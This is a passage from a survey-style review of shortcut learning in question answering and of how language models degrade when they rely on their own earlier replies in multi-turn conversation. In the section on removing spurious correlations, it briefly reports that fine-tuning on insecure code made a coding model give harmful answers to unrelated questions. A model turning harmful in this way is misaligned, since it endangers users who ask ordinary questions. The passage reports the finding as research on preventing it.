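A model can even pick up cues from the examples in its prompt, without any further training. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) calls these cues "acquired shortcuts" and includes those based on text position and word overlap. In an extreme case from *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models eight examples all labelled "cat" and then asked them to classify descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B still got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

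A model could reasonably infer from eight identical labels that the task is always to answer "cat", so giving that answer isn't clearly a failure to understand the descriptions. The models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters, and most weren't trained as chat assistants.

Larger models and explicit reasoning reduce some position effects. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters generally had the worst bias. When models wrote out long reasoning before answering, the position of the relevant information made almost no difference. These results are about how trained models use a prompt, so they don't show that the models would avoid relying on a position cue in further training. Reasoning also doesn't remove every position effect. Sinha and colleagues found that most models were worse at noticing a change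 of subject when it came later in the conversation, although reasoning models declined more gradually.

### Changing the data, the training signal or the input

Researchers can try to prevent shortcuts by changing the training data, what training rewards, or what the model receives as input. The results are hard to compare, partly because reading comprehension lacked public test sets designed to expose shortcuts, a gap Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) criticised in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*.

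Changing the data means adding examples on which the shortcut fails, as ShARC-Mod and hard negatives do. Training on a model's own earlier answers similarly exposes it to conversation histories that gold data leaves out. The approach works best when researchers know which pattern to break, but the proportion of counterexamples needed varies widely. Yang and colleagues found that one cue lost its effect when 30% of the examples with the cue contradicted it. Shinoda and colleagues found that BERT needed 70% counterexamples before it did equally well on answers inside and outside the first sentence. Changing the proportion almost never closed the gap for the shortcuts based on similar words and answer types.

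New data can also leave another shortcut in place. Lai and colleagues trained models only on hard questions from their first dataset, but the models still did much better on the shortcut versions. They suspected that the models were guessing among names of the right type, which is easier when there is only one. So they replaced the names in the hard passages with random people, places and times, so that the answer to a "who" question might be "America". After training on these passages alone, the models did about equally well on both versions.

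**Changing the training signal** can help when the data still contains the pattern. Yang and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each tool call was necessary, and penalised the unnecessary ones. This nearly eliminated the extra searches without lowering accuracy, but the method depends on how well the second model judges which calls are necessary.

Some methods try to find the unwanted pattern automatically. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one that looks for a hidden factor linked to the task and blocks training updates that would make the model rely on it. In one test, ordinary training on insecure code made a coding model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method prevented this while keeping 98% of the gain in task performance. But no such method can supply the missing examples that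 might help a model learn to handle returns to an earlier topic.

**Changing the input** can remove the cue, but it may also remove useful information. Without position marks, Chiang and colleagues' QuAC models were less vulnerable to the repeat attack but also less accurate on ordinary passages. Even without the marks, a model can find earlier answers in the passage if it receives their wording.

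A gentler option is to vary the cue instead of removing it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) edits the cue in several ways when someone uses the model, and combines the resulting predictions. This requires no retraining or labelled examples, but the user has to know what the shortcut is and be able to edit it without changing the correct answer. It is easy to edit a meaningless tag this way, but harder to edit an earlier answer that the next question refers to.

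## Benchmarks that supply the correct earlier answers

Standard evaluation on CoQA and QuAC gives the system the correct answers to earlier questions (the gold history), so a system that gets one question wrong starts the next as if it had got it right. In real use, it would have to rely on its own earlier answers.

In *Do not let the history haunt you*, Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020) ran SDNet on CoQA twice, once with the correct earlier answers and once with SDNet's own. In one conversation, about a girl and her dog who walk into the woods, a question about how the girl felt is followed by "How about the dog?" The correct answer is "acting very interested", but SDNet answered "little" both times. The next question is "How did he feel?" Given the correct earlier answers, SDNet replied "was acting very interested". Given its own, it replied "was thinking of turning back", which is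 what the girl was thinking.

The benchmark gave SDNet the gold answer about the dog, which also contains the answer to the next question. SDNet could therefore have got the next question right by repeating part of its input. Mandya and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that systems need correct context.

### Stored questions and live questions

In a live conversation, a person H chooses each question in light of the system's earlier answers:

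Qᵢ = H(Q₁, A₁, …, Qᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ₋₁)

A benchmark replaces H with stored questions, which someone wrote in response to the correct answers. Both gold and predicted histories therefore differ from a live conversation. In a gold history, the questions and answers fit together, but the answers aren't the system's own. A predicted history uses the system's own answers but keeps the questions that someone wrote in response to the correct ones. This mismatch makes the results below harder to interpret.

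### How far scores fall

Ohsugi, Saito and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple but Effective Method to Incorporate Multi-turn Context with BERT*, made the comparison a year before Mandya and colleagues, and Siblini and colleagues repeated it with history answer embedding, the method that marks earlier answers in BERT's input. All of them trained their systems on gold histories. The F1 scores were:

| System | Dataset | Gold history | Predicted history | No earlier answers |
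|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Ohsugi and colleagues) | QuAC | 65.4 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| BERT (Ohsugi and colleagues) | CoQA | 79.6 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
| SDNet (Mandya and colleagues) | CoQA | 76.0 | 71.6 | – |
| BERT with marked answers (Siblini and colleagues) | QuAC | 63.4 | 53.5 | 54.8 |
| BERT with marked answers and turn numbers (Siblini and colleagues) | QuAC | 64.4 | 54.2 | 54.8 |

On QuAC, the systems did better with the correct earlier answers than similar systems did with none, but worse than those systems when given their own earlier answers. If a system has learned to look near the previous answer, as Chiang and colleagues found on QuAC, it will look in the wrong part of the passage when that answer is wrong.

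Ohsugi and colleagues' system lost only 2.4 points on CoQA without the earlier answers. They point out that CoQA's questioners, unlike QuAC's, could see the passage. CoQA's questions are therefore closer to the passage's wording, so the earlier questions could make up for the missing answers.

The overall averages also hide which questions are affected. Mandya and colleagues grouped the questions about CoQA's children's stories by length:

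| Tokens in the question | Gold history | Predicted history | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.4 | 38.2 | 25.2 |
| 3–4 | 59.9 | 50.3 | 9.6 |
| 5–6 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 6.1 |
| 7–9 | 60.2 | 56.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 or more | 60.2 | 60.4 | –0.2 |

Very short questions look the easiest with a gold history, but they are by far the hardest when the history contains the model's own predicted answers. This makes sense because a question like "Where?" gets nearly all its meaning from the conversation. People also need the history to answer such questions.

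There is weaker evidence that mistakes accumulate as a conversation goes on. On the same stories, SDNet lost 5.7 points in conversations of fewer than 12 questions and 6.8 in longer ones. Most of the loss seems to come from the previous one or two answers, which are the only ones SDNet receives.

### Why gold histories make exclusion safe

When a benchmark supplies the correct earlier answers, a system can also raise its score by ruling them out. Siblini and colleagues took a BERT reader that had no access to the conversation history and blocked it from returning any words from the correct answers of the previous six turns. Its score on QuAC rose from 54.8 to 56.9, although it still had no other information about the conversation.

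They then applied the same rule to a list of correct answers to see how much harm it could do. The score fell only from 95.6 to 92.7, because QuAC's answers rarely overlap. The list started below 100 because many questions have several accepted answers of different lengths. Exclusion therefore helps a weak reader more than it hurts it. BERT with marked answers fell slightly under the rule, from 63.4 to 62.5, as we would expect if it already avoided the marked words.

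The rule is safe only when the excluded words are the correct answers to earlier questions. If the history contains the system's own predictions instead, a system that has already answered "Samuel" in the bakery conversation will exclude "Samuel" when asked "Who else?", even though that is the stored answer.

### What people found when they talked to the systems

Li and colleagues tested four systems in live conversations about 100 QuAC passages. BERT received the last two turns as text. GraphFlow used a network that links words in the question, the history and the passage. HAM marked earlier answers and learned which turns to attend to. ExCorD was trained on both the original questions and versions rewritten to make sense on their own.

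Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk asked each system 8 to 12 questions without seeing the passage, then read the passage and judged the answers. Li and colleagues noticed that workers tended to mark "cannot answer" as wrong without checking, and to accept any answer of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question. So two more people checked each conversation. They had to decide whether a question was answerable before they saw the system's reply, and the majority of the three judgements counted. This produced 1,446 conversations with 15,059 question-answer pairs.

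| Test | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Predicted history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Live conversation (accuracy judged by people) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

The scores in the last row can't be compared directly with the others, because people can accept any correct answer to an open question, while F1 compares the answer with a few stored ones. The rankings can still be compared. With a gold history, GraphFlow beats BERT, and ExCorD has a clear lead over HAM. In live conversation, GraphFlow comes last, and HAM and ExCorD are nearly level. With the predicted history, all four systems rank in the same order as people put them, although ExCorD's lead is exaggerated.

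The rankings cover only four systems and differ only in the order of one pair. GraphFlow did poorly because it uses a separate network to decide whether a question is unanswerable, and this network rarely classifies one as unanswerable. In live conversation, GraphFlow recognised 72.5% of the unanswerable questions, while the other systems recognised at least 93%. On answerable questions alone, people rated GraphFlow above BERT, at 83.2% against 75.9%.

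A system's dependence on the gold history still matters. GraphFlow recognised 59.3% of QuAC's unanswerable questions with a gold history but only 33.0% with its own, a far bigger drop than for any other system. Its F1 on answerable questions also fell by 12.1 points. With a gold history, it had the highest F1 of the four systems on answerable questions, but people ranked it third.

The systems also changed what people asked, an effect that no set of stored questions can reproduce. About a third of the questions to BERT, HAM and ExCorD were unanswerable, compared with 20.2% of the stored QuAC questions. Li and colleagues explain that people find it harder to follow up on a wrong or missing answer, so they ask open questions or ask about things the passage doesn't cover. GraphFlow gave an answer more often, right or wrong, and only 20.6% of the questions it received were unanswerable.

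### Questions that no longer make sense

A lower score with a predicted history isn't always the system's fault. Li and colleagues read 100 QuAC conversations with ExCorD's own answers in the history and found that 23% of the stored questions had become invalid. They sorted these into three types:

| Problem | Share of invalid questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A word refers to something missing from the history | 44.0% | The system doesn't name a band's first song, and the next question is "How did it fare?" |
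| The question doesn't fit the conversation | 39.1% | The system doesn't mention that Billy Graham had mumps, and the next question asks if he retired after his diagnosis. |
| The correct answer has changed | 16.9% | The system says that one bassist left a band, when the stored answer is that another returned. The next question is about "this change in crew". |

Many of these problems arise even when the system makes no mistake. Among the questions with a missing reference, 37.0% followed an open question to which ExCorD had given a different but correct answer. Another 13.6% depended on an extra detail in a longer gold answer. About half followed a wrong answer or a wrong "cannot answer".

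ExCorD's overall score fell 6.5 points when it used its own earlier answers instead of the correct ones. If the invalid questions accounted for the entire loss, its score on those questions would have fallen by an average of 28 points. That is quite possible, so we can't infer from the size of the overall drop how much of it reflects a real weakness.

Li and colleagues tried to repair the questions automatically. Their method uses a coreference model, a program that works out which expressions refer to the same thing. It has three steps:

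1. Run the coreference model on the stored question twice, once with the gold history and once with the predicted history.
2. Compare what each pronoun or phrase in the question refers to. If the two results have no words in common, treat the question as invalid.
3. Replace the pronoun or phrase with whatever it refers to in the gold history.

The rewritten version of "How did it fare?" would then contain the song's title. In a manual check of 100 conversations, 72% of the questions the method flagged were invalid (its precision), and it caught 72% of all the invalid questions (its recall). It rewrote 68% of the correctly flagged questions properly, so it repaired about half of the invalid questions. Some of the other rewrites were ungrammatical, such as "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?"

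Rewriting the flagged questions hardly changed the scores. ExCorD rose from 61.2 to 61.9 and HAM from 57.2 to 57.3, while BERT fell by 0.1 and GraphFlow by 1.4. Errors in the rewriting don't fully explain this, because ExCorD reached only 61.7 when Li and colleagues replaced the flagged questions with standalone versions written by people. Missing references therefore probably account for only a small part of the drop. But the standalone questions were longer than the ones the systems had trained on, which could have cancelled out some of the benefit.

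Rewriting brought the results closer to human judgement for most pairs of systems. Li and colleagues checked whether each automatic test ranked the same system higher as people did on each passage. Gold histories matched human judgement least often, but every method matched it on fewer than 70% of passages. Rewriting also restores some of the information that is supposed to be missing from a predicted history. For example, it can put the song's title in the next question, which a real user who never learned the title wouldn't do.

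### Training systems on their own answers

A system trained only on correct histories has no chance to learn how to handle a wrong one, a problem called exposure bias. Mandya and colleagues tried to reduce it with a form of scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own answers into the training histories.

They first trained SDNet in the usual way, then trained it further, using a coin flip to choose between the correct answer and SDNet's own for each earlier question. On children's stories, this raised its score with a predicted history from 54.1 to 59.1, not far below the 61.6 it reached with a gold history. Mixing the answers from near the start of training gave a score of only 54.8, perhaps because the model's early answers were poor.

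Gains on the other kinds of text were smaller, between 0.8 and 2.1 points. Mandya and colleagues didn't report results for a model given the same amount of extra training on correct answers alone, so part of the gain may come from longer training.

During training, Siblini and colleagues increasingly replaced the correct earlier answers with the model's own. Their best system's score rose from 54.2 to 58.1 when the history contained predicted answers and fell from 64.4 to 62.4 when it contained correct ones. The system also relied less on ruling out answers already used. When they falsely marked the correct answer as already used, it scored 51.6, compared with 40.7 for the version trained only on correct answers.

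But a much simpler system, a BERT reader, did just as well, scoring 58.3. It received the earlier questions but no earlier answers, so its score is the same whichever history the tester chooses. Siblini and colleagues suggest that the best approach would combine earlier questions with answers the system has learned to treat more cautiously.

In *Realistic Conversational Question Answering with Answer Selection based on Calibrated Confidence*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2023) tested that combination, with disappointing results. On QuAC, their BERT reader scored 55.4 with only the earlier questions and 55.8 when it also had all its own earlier answers. Mandya and colleagues' method also scored 55.8, and Siblini and colleagues' scored 54.2.

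Jeong and colleagues had more success by leaving out answers that were probably wrong. They ran the model several times with random parts of the network switched off, measured how uncertain the averaged prediction was, and dropped an earlier answer from the history if the uncertainty was too high. This raised the score to 57.4, still below the 59.9 the reader reached with a gold history.

Dropping an answer from the history can also cause a mistake. In a conversation about the pop group Girls Aloud, the user asked "What else did they do?" twice. The first time, the system correctly answered that they had co-written an autobiography, but it was uncertain of this answer and therefore dropped it from the history. The second time, it gave the same answer because nothing in its input showed that it had already mentioned the book.

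### Testing the use of history in five settings

A gold history is only one of the favourable conditions in a standard test. The system also gets a large training set and a test on the same kind of text. *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* compares ways of supplying the history in five settings:

- **Standard:** the researchers train and test on QuAC.
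- **More resources:** they use a larger network and train it on CoQA first.
- **Less data:** they train on between 1% and 20% of QuAC.
- **New domains:** they train on QuAC and test on CoQA and on DoQA, a set of conversations about cooking, films and travel from an online forum.
- **Noisy history:** they test on the live conversations that Li and colleagues collected, which include wrong answers.

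To separate the effect of the history from the general strength of the model, they built every method on the same language model, Longformer, and measured its gain over a version with no history:

gain = 100 × (F1 with history − F1 without history) ÷ F1 without history.

In the setting with more resources, the version without conversation history scored 65.6 on QuAC, higher than several earlier systems that used history. Someone comparing raw scores could therefore easily attribute an improvement to a method for handling conversation when it came from a better language model.

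The percentage gains were as follows, with averages for less data and new domains:

| How the system gets the history | Standard | More resources | Less data | New domains | Noisy history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns as text | 8.9 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| Rewritten question only | 7.0 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 12.2 |
| Rewritten questions in training (ExCorD) | 11.8 | 12.3 | 6.3 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
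| Marked answers | 14.2 | 11.4 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 16.0 |
| Marked answers with turn numbers | 15.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Text markers in the passage | 16.2 | 13.7 | 13.6 | 19.6 | 24.9 |

The advantage of marking earlier answers shrinks sharply with little training data or in new domains. With 800 training examples, the version with turn numbers scored 40.5, below the 45.0 of the system with no history. The researchers suspect the cause is the extra lists of numbers that represent these marks. The network has to learn them from scratch, which takes a lot of data, and may fit them too closely to QuAC.

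Their alternative, in the last row, puts the marks into the passage as ordinary text. A number in angle brackets before and after each earlier answer shows how recent that answer is. The model needs no new parts and can use what it has already learned about text.

The researchers also tested which features of the markers helped, using 10% of the training data. Without any history, the model scored 52.9. Markers in random places raised the score to 53.8, markers around the earlier answers but without numbers raised it to 59.6, and the full method raised it to 61.3. Adding the text of all the earlier questions and answers raised the score to only 61.5.

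The most robust method in the study works almost entirely by showing the model where the earlier answers are. The model can still read the marked words, unlike the position-only models of Chiang and colleagues, which received zeros in place of those words. But it did nearly as well without the earlier questions as with them, so performing well with less data and in new domains doesn't establish whether a model follows the conversation.

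The results with noisy histories seem to conflict with those of Siblini and colleagues, who found that marks on a system's own answers did not help. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues' workers wrote their questions after seeing the system's answers, so the questions fit the history even when an answer was wrong. Another is that most of the answers were right. If the first reason holds, some of the loss in tests with predicted histories comes from stored questions that don't fit the history.

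The question selection also made this setting easier. The researchers needed correct answers to score against, so they kept a question only if the system in the original conversation had answered it correctly. This removed many of the cases in which errors in the history had caused that system to answer incorrectly.

### Language models and newer benchmarks

Prompted language models can also lose much of their score without gold histories. In *CoDi* (2024), Huber, Einolghozati and colleagues describe the gold history as the standard approach and compare it with a predicted one. With the predicted history, Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) fell from 34.6 to 16.2 F1 on QuAC, and a seven-billion-parameter Llama-style model fell from 26.0 to 17.6. Another model of that size, which Huber and colleagues had trained on a million artificial conversations, fell only from 39.6 to 37.4.

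Some of this may have little to do with following the conversation. *MT-Eval* (2024) points out that correct replies in the history also serve as worked examples. In one of its experiments, models classified documents better when the history contained other, randomly chosen documents with their correct labels. *OmniAssistBench* (2026) found that models given correct earlier answers quickly adopted the format of those answers, which were usually shorter than the models' own. On QuAC, where F1 penalises extra words, a model could gain a lot just by matching the length of the gold answers.

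Answer length can't explain every drop, though. For CoQA, Huber and colleagues measured only recall, which doesn't penalise long answers, and Phi-3 still fell from 89.0 to 78.8. All these models are small and from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Separate experiments examine how larger language models are misled by their own replies.

Some newer benchmarks still supply earlier replies, sometimes for good reason. *MT-Bench-101* (2024) does so for tasks such as self-correction, which test the relevant ability only at the second turn. Others, such as *RMTBench*, a role-playing test by Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2025), store only the user's messages and have the model write every reply. This avoids gold histories, but the user's later messages still can't respond to what the model said.

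A language model can also play the user, an existing approach that *One Battle After Another* (2025) describes. Each question can then follow from the system's own answers, without the cost of hiring people. But different systems no longer get the same questions, which was also a problem in Li and colleagues' live conversations.

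## Language models that rely on their own earlier replies

Trained readers scored lower on CoQA and QuAC when they had to use their own earlier answers. A prompted language model may have the same problem, because its earlier replies are part of the text it continues. If one of them is wrong, the model can build on the mistake instead of going back to the passage. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of conversations with language models, says that most models do this. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the more limited claim that earlier replies often mislead a model but sometimes help it, depending on the model and the task.

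### Early scores on CoQA and QuAC

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) was an early sign that a language model could answer questions in a conversation without training on the task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues gave it a CoQA passage, the conversation so far and a cue for an answer, and let it continue the text. It scored 55 F1, which matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on CoQA's 127,000 questions. A BERT-based system trained on the task was already close to the human score of 89.

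*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* also reports, from an inspection of some of GPT-2's answers, that the model often used simple retrieval heuristics, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. The bakery passage has four names, so picking one at random would be right a quarter of the time. The paper doesn't report how many of GPT-2's correct answers came from such heuristics.

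GPT-3 followed in 2020. It was far larger, and its results on the two datasets were very different:

| | CoQA | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with no examples in the prompt | 81.5 | 41.5 |
| GPT-3 with one example | 84.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3 with several examples | 85.0 | 44.3 |
| Best trained system at the time | 90.7 | 74.4 |
| People | 88.8 | 81.1 |

GPT-3 came within four points of people on CoQA but was 30 points behind the best trained system on QuAC. Part of the QuAC gap probably reflects answer length rather than trouble following a conversation, since a few examples aren't enough to learn how long QuAC's answers should be. The same problem probably held back BiDAF++ when it was trained on CoQA alone. GPT-3 also had no position marks and little chance to learn that the next answer is usually nearby, so its low score may partly reflect the lack of this shortcut.

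Standard scores like these rest on gold histories, so they don't show how a language model copes with its own mistakes.

### Giving a model its task in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 language models on the same tasks, given either all at once or over several turns. The roughly 600 instructions covered writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. The researchers split each instruction into pieces. In the multi-turn version, another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

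In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he takes to accumulate 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the conversational version, the user can mention the melting last. A model that has already answered "three hours" then has to discard that answer even though it is still in the conversation.

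On average, the models scored 39% lower when they got the instructions piece by piece over several messages. When they got all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original score, so splitting and rewording the instructions did little harm by themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, two of the strongest models tested, lost about as much as the small models, and so did the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

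The models also became much less consistent. Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times and measured the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores. The gap more than doubled in conversation, while the 90th percentile score fell by only 16%. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, reduced GPT-4o's gap to 2.8 points on complete instructions. The gap was still about 30 points in conversation, where a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the exchange.

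Two further versions of the test repeated the user's information. These are the average scores on code, databases, tools and maths:

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
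| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The last row shows most clearly that something in the earlier conversation lowered GPT-4o's score. The final message contained everything the model needed, yet the model scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list without a conversation before it.

Laban and Hayashi suspect that models' own premature answers hurt their performance. On code and maths, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Their answers also grew longer with each attempt, as if they were adding to old solutions instead of starting again. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions.

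These patterns fit the explanation but don't prove it. The problems that models answer early may differ from the ones on which they wait, and the user's scattered messages could also have affected the results. Testing the explanation requires changing the models' replies while keeping the user's messages the same.

### Taking the replies away

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, did this with 48 of the maths problems. Each model answered after every user message, once with its own earlier replies in view and once with only the user's messages. The table gives the number of problems it got right at the end:

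| Model | With its own replies | User's messages only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 |

The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B but not for Llama 4 Scout. Mistral-7B's failures show that a model can also repeat a reply that was correct earlier in the conversation. It had been replying that it needed more information, and it tended to keep saying so after the user had supplied everything.

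In a second experiment, Şenol had models keep track of changing quantities, such as budgets and stock levels, for 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions didn't get harder. The models' reasoning remained much more coherent than accurate, so a user who didn't know the right answers would have had little warning. Replacing the conversation with a correct summary of the current quantities prevented most of the loss. This is a good remedy, but it doesn't show that the models' earlier replies caused the loss, because the summary also did the tracking for them.

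In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between people and chatbots, where people don't usually reveal a maths problem one fact at a time. They asked four models, the largest being GPT-5.2, to write the next reply with different amounts of the conversation history. GPT-5 then judged these replies against ones written with the full history.

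Replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often improved results. Keeping only the latest exchange was often enough. Removing all the replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and removing the whole history lowered it substantially.

Models can manage with so little partly because many messages don't depend on the conversation. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of the later messages made sense by themselves. CoQA and QuAC have a much larger share of follow-up questions, so the results may not carry over to them.

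The main comparison used the replies recorded in the original conversations, which other models had often written. It therefore tests whether a model needs the earlier replies more than whether it relies on its own. When Huang and colleagues gave each model its own replies instead, removing them often made little difference to the quality of its answers.

They then looked for errors that spread from one reply to the next. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later asked for code that used t-SNE instead. The model wrongly kept a setting from the UMAP code, but wrote correct code when the earlier reply was missing. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found this kind of carry-over in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. The most common type was continuing with an earlier approach after the user asked for something else.

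Huang and colleagues took the replies with the three most common types of error, replaced the replies before them with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no carry-over in any of the new answers. This partly follows from the definition, because a false statement counts as carried over only if it appeared in an earlier reply, and the unrelated text didn't contain it. A count of how many new answers were correct would have been more convincing.

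Removing replies would also be a poor general policy for questions about a passage. If the bakery conversation contained "Who helped on the first day?" but not the answer "Priya", a model couldn't determine whether the answer to "Who else?" was Priya or Samuel.

### Replacing the replies, all together or one at a time

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between complete and divided instructions with five models, including some newer ones. The newer models still did worse when they received the instructions in pieces, but their scores fell somewhat less than GPT-4o's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for GPT-4o.

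They then replayed the finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577.

A shorter context doesn't explain the improvement. Li and colleagues tested this on 264 conversations by repeating "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply. The short replacement raised the score by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. However, one repeated word is probably easier for the model to ignore than ordinary text of the same length.

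Replacing the replies had large effects in both directions, although the average gain was small. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software tools but fell by 0.133 on code, perhaps because an earlier program is often a useful draft. DeepSeek V3.2's average fell by 0.149, while the other four models improved. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, replacing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures.

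To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than with the complete instruction. They replaced one reply at a time, kept the user's messages unchanged, and had the model regenerate its later replies. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. Most replacements (57.6%) did not change the score, while 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it.

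The 63.7% is easy to overinterpret. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, and so about six chances to improve. If each attempt independently had a 15% chance of improving the score by luck, 62% of conversations would improve at least once. Some luck was clearly involved, because when Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. A fair baseline would be to run each failed conversation six more times without replacing anything.

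The choice of conversations also biased the results toward improvement. Two thirds were on tasks with a right or wrong answer, and the model had failed all of those, so a replacement could raise the score on these but not lower it.

The distance between a reply and the final question had almost no relation to the effect of replacing that reply, which sets these results apart from the older work on position. Unlike a reader that searches near the previous answer, the models weren't simply relying on their most recent reply.

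The replays keep the user's original messages, as the benchmarks with stored questions do, so they show how a model responds to an edited transcript but not how a whole conversation would have gone.

### Questions about documents, images and recordings

Most of these tasks aren't questions about a passage. In the maths problems, each new message changes the problem, and an early answer is often wrong because the model lacked a fact. In CoQA or QuAC, the model has the passage from the start, and a later question doesn't change the answer to an earlier one.

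Losses are probably smaller on questions about passages. Laban and Hayashi think models are more vulnerable when they have to compose and revise an answer than in extractive question answering, where they pick the answer out of a text. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither did worse than when it received the whole document at once. Each pair of sentences was largely a separate task, so the models had little to revise.

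Of the six main tasks Li and colleagues tested, summarising documents is the closest to reading a passage, and their models' scores on it were the most stable. But the scores of some of the 15 older models still fell a lot, GPT-4.1's from 26.5 to 13.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 31.2 to 24.9. The documents arrived over several turns, and the models neglected those in the middle. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns. This is a failure to use text from earlier user messages rather than a case of relying on an earlier reply.

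A demonstration in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, is closer to answering questions about a passage. The models received a document that combined parts of two research articles, but they weren't told this. When they received the document and the questions together, all of them noticed the mixture. When they received the document first and the questions afterwards, some invented information. But the demonstration used only one document, and the first question was leading, so the models' own replies may not have caused this.

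Questions about an image resemble questions about a passage, because the evidence stays the same throughout the conversation. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested five small models with and without the earlier conversation. When the models had the earlier conversation, one measure of invented content was 11.7 percentage points higher, and their answers covered less of what was in the image. The models tended to repeat and extend their earlier claims instead of looking for new details.

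The cleanest design is in *When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which uses video and audio clips to build pairs of conversations that end with the same question, clip and correct answer. Suppose a user shows a clip with a car and asks what colour it is, then shows a second clip and asks the model to answer the first question again. In one version, the car is blue in both clips, so the earlier answer is still right. In the other, the car is red in the first clip and blue in the second, so the earlier answer is out of date. The model needs the earlier question in both versions, but reusing the earlier answer gives the right answer only in the first.

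In a second set of pairs, the model instead gets a new question about an earlier clip, and the latest clip suggests a wrong answer either weakly or strongly. In both sets, Sun and colleagues also gave the model the question and the right clip without a conversation, to check that it could answer.

Across 13 models, median accuracy on open questions was 93.7% with direct input and 72.3% in conversation. Most of the drop came from conversations with five clips. In these, the median was 79.5% when the earlier answer was still right and 48.5% when it was out of date. On questions about an earlier clip, the median fell from 78.9% with a weak distraction to 19.9% with a strong one.

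The difference between models is clearest in short conversations with four answer options, where guessing would score 25%:

| Model | Direct question | Earlier answer still right | Earlier answer out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepAudio 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 98.6 | 98.6 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.6 | 97.0 | 67.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 11.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 6.4 |

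Audio Flamingo 3 and StepAudio 3 would have ranked equally on a test in which the earlier answer stayed correct. When the answer changed, Audio Flamingo 3 scored far below chance, so it must have favored particular wrong options, most likely the earlier answer.

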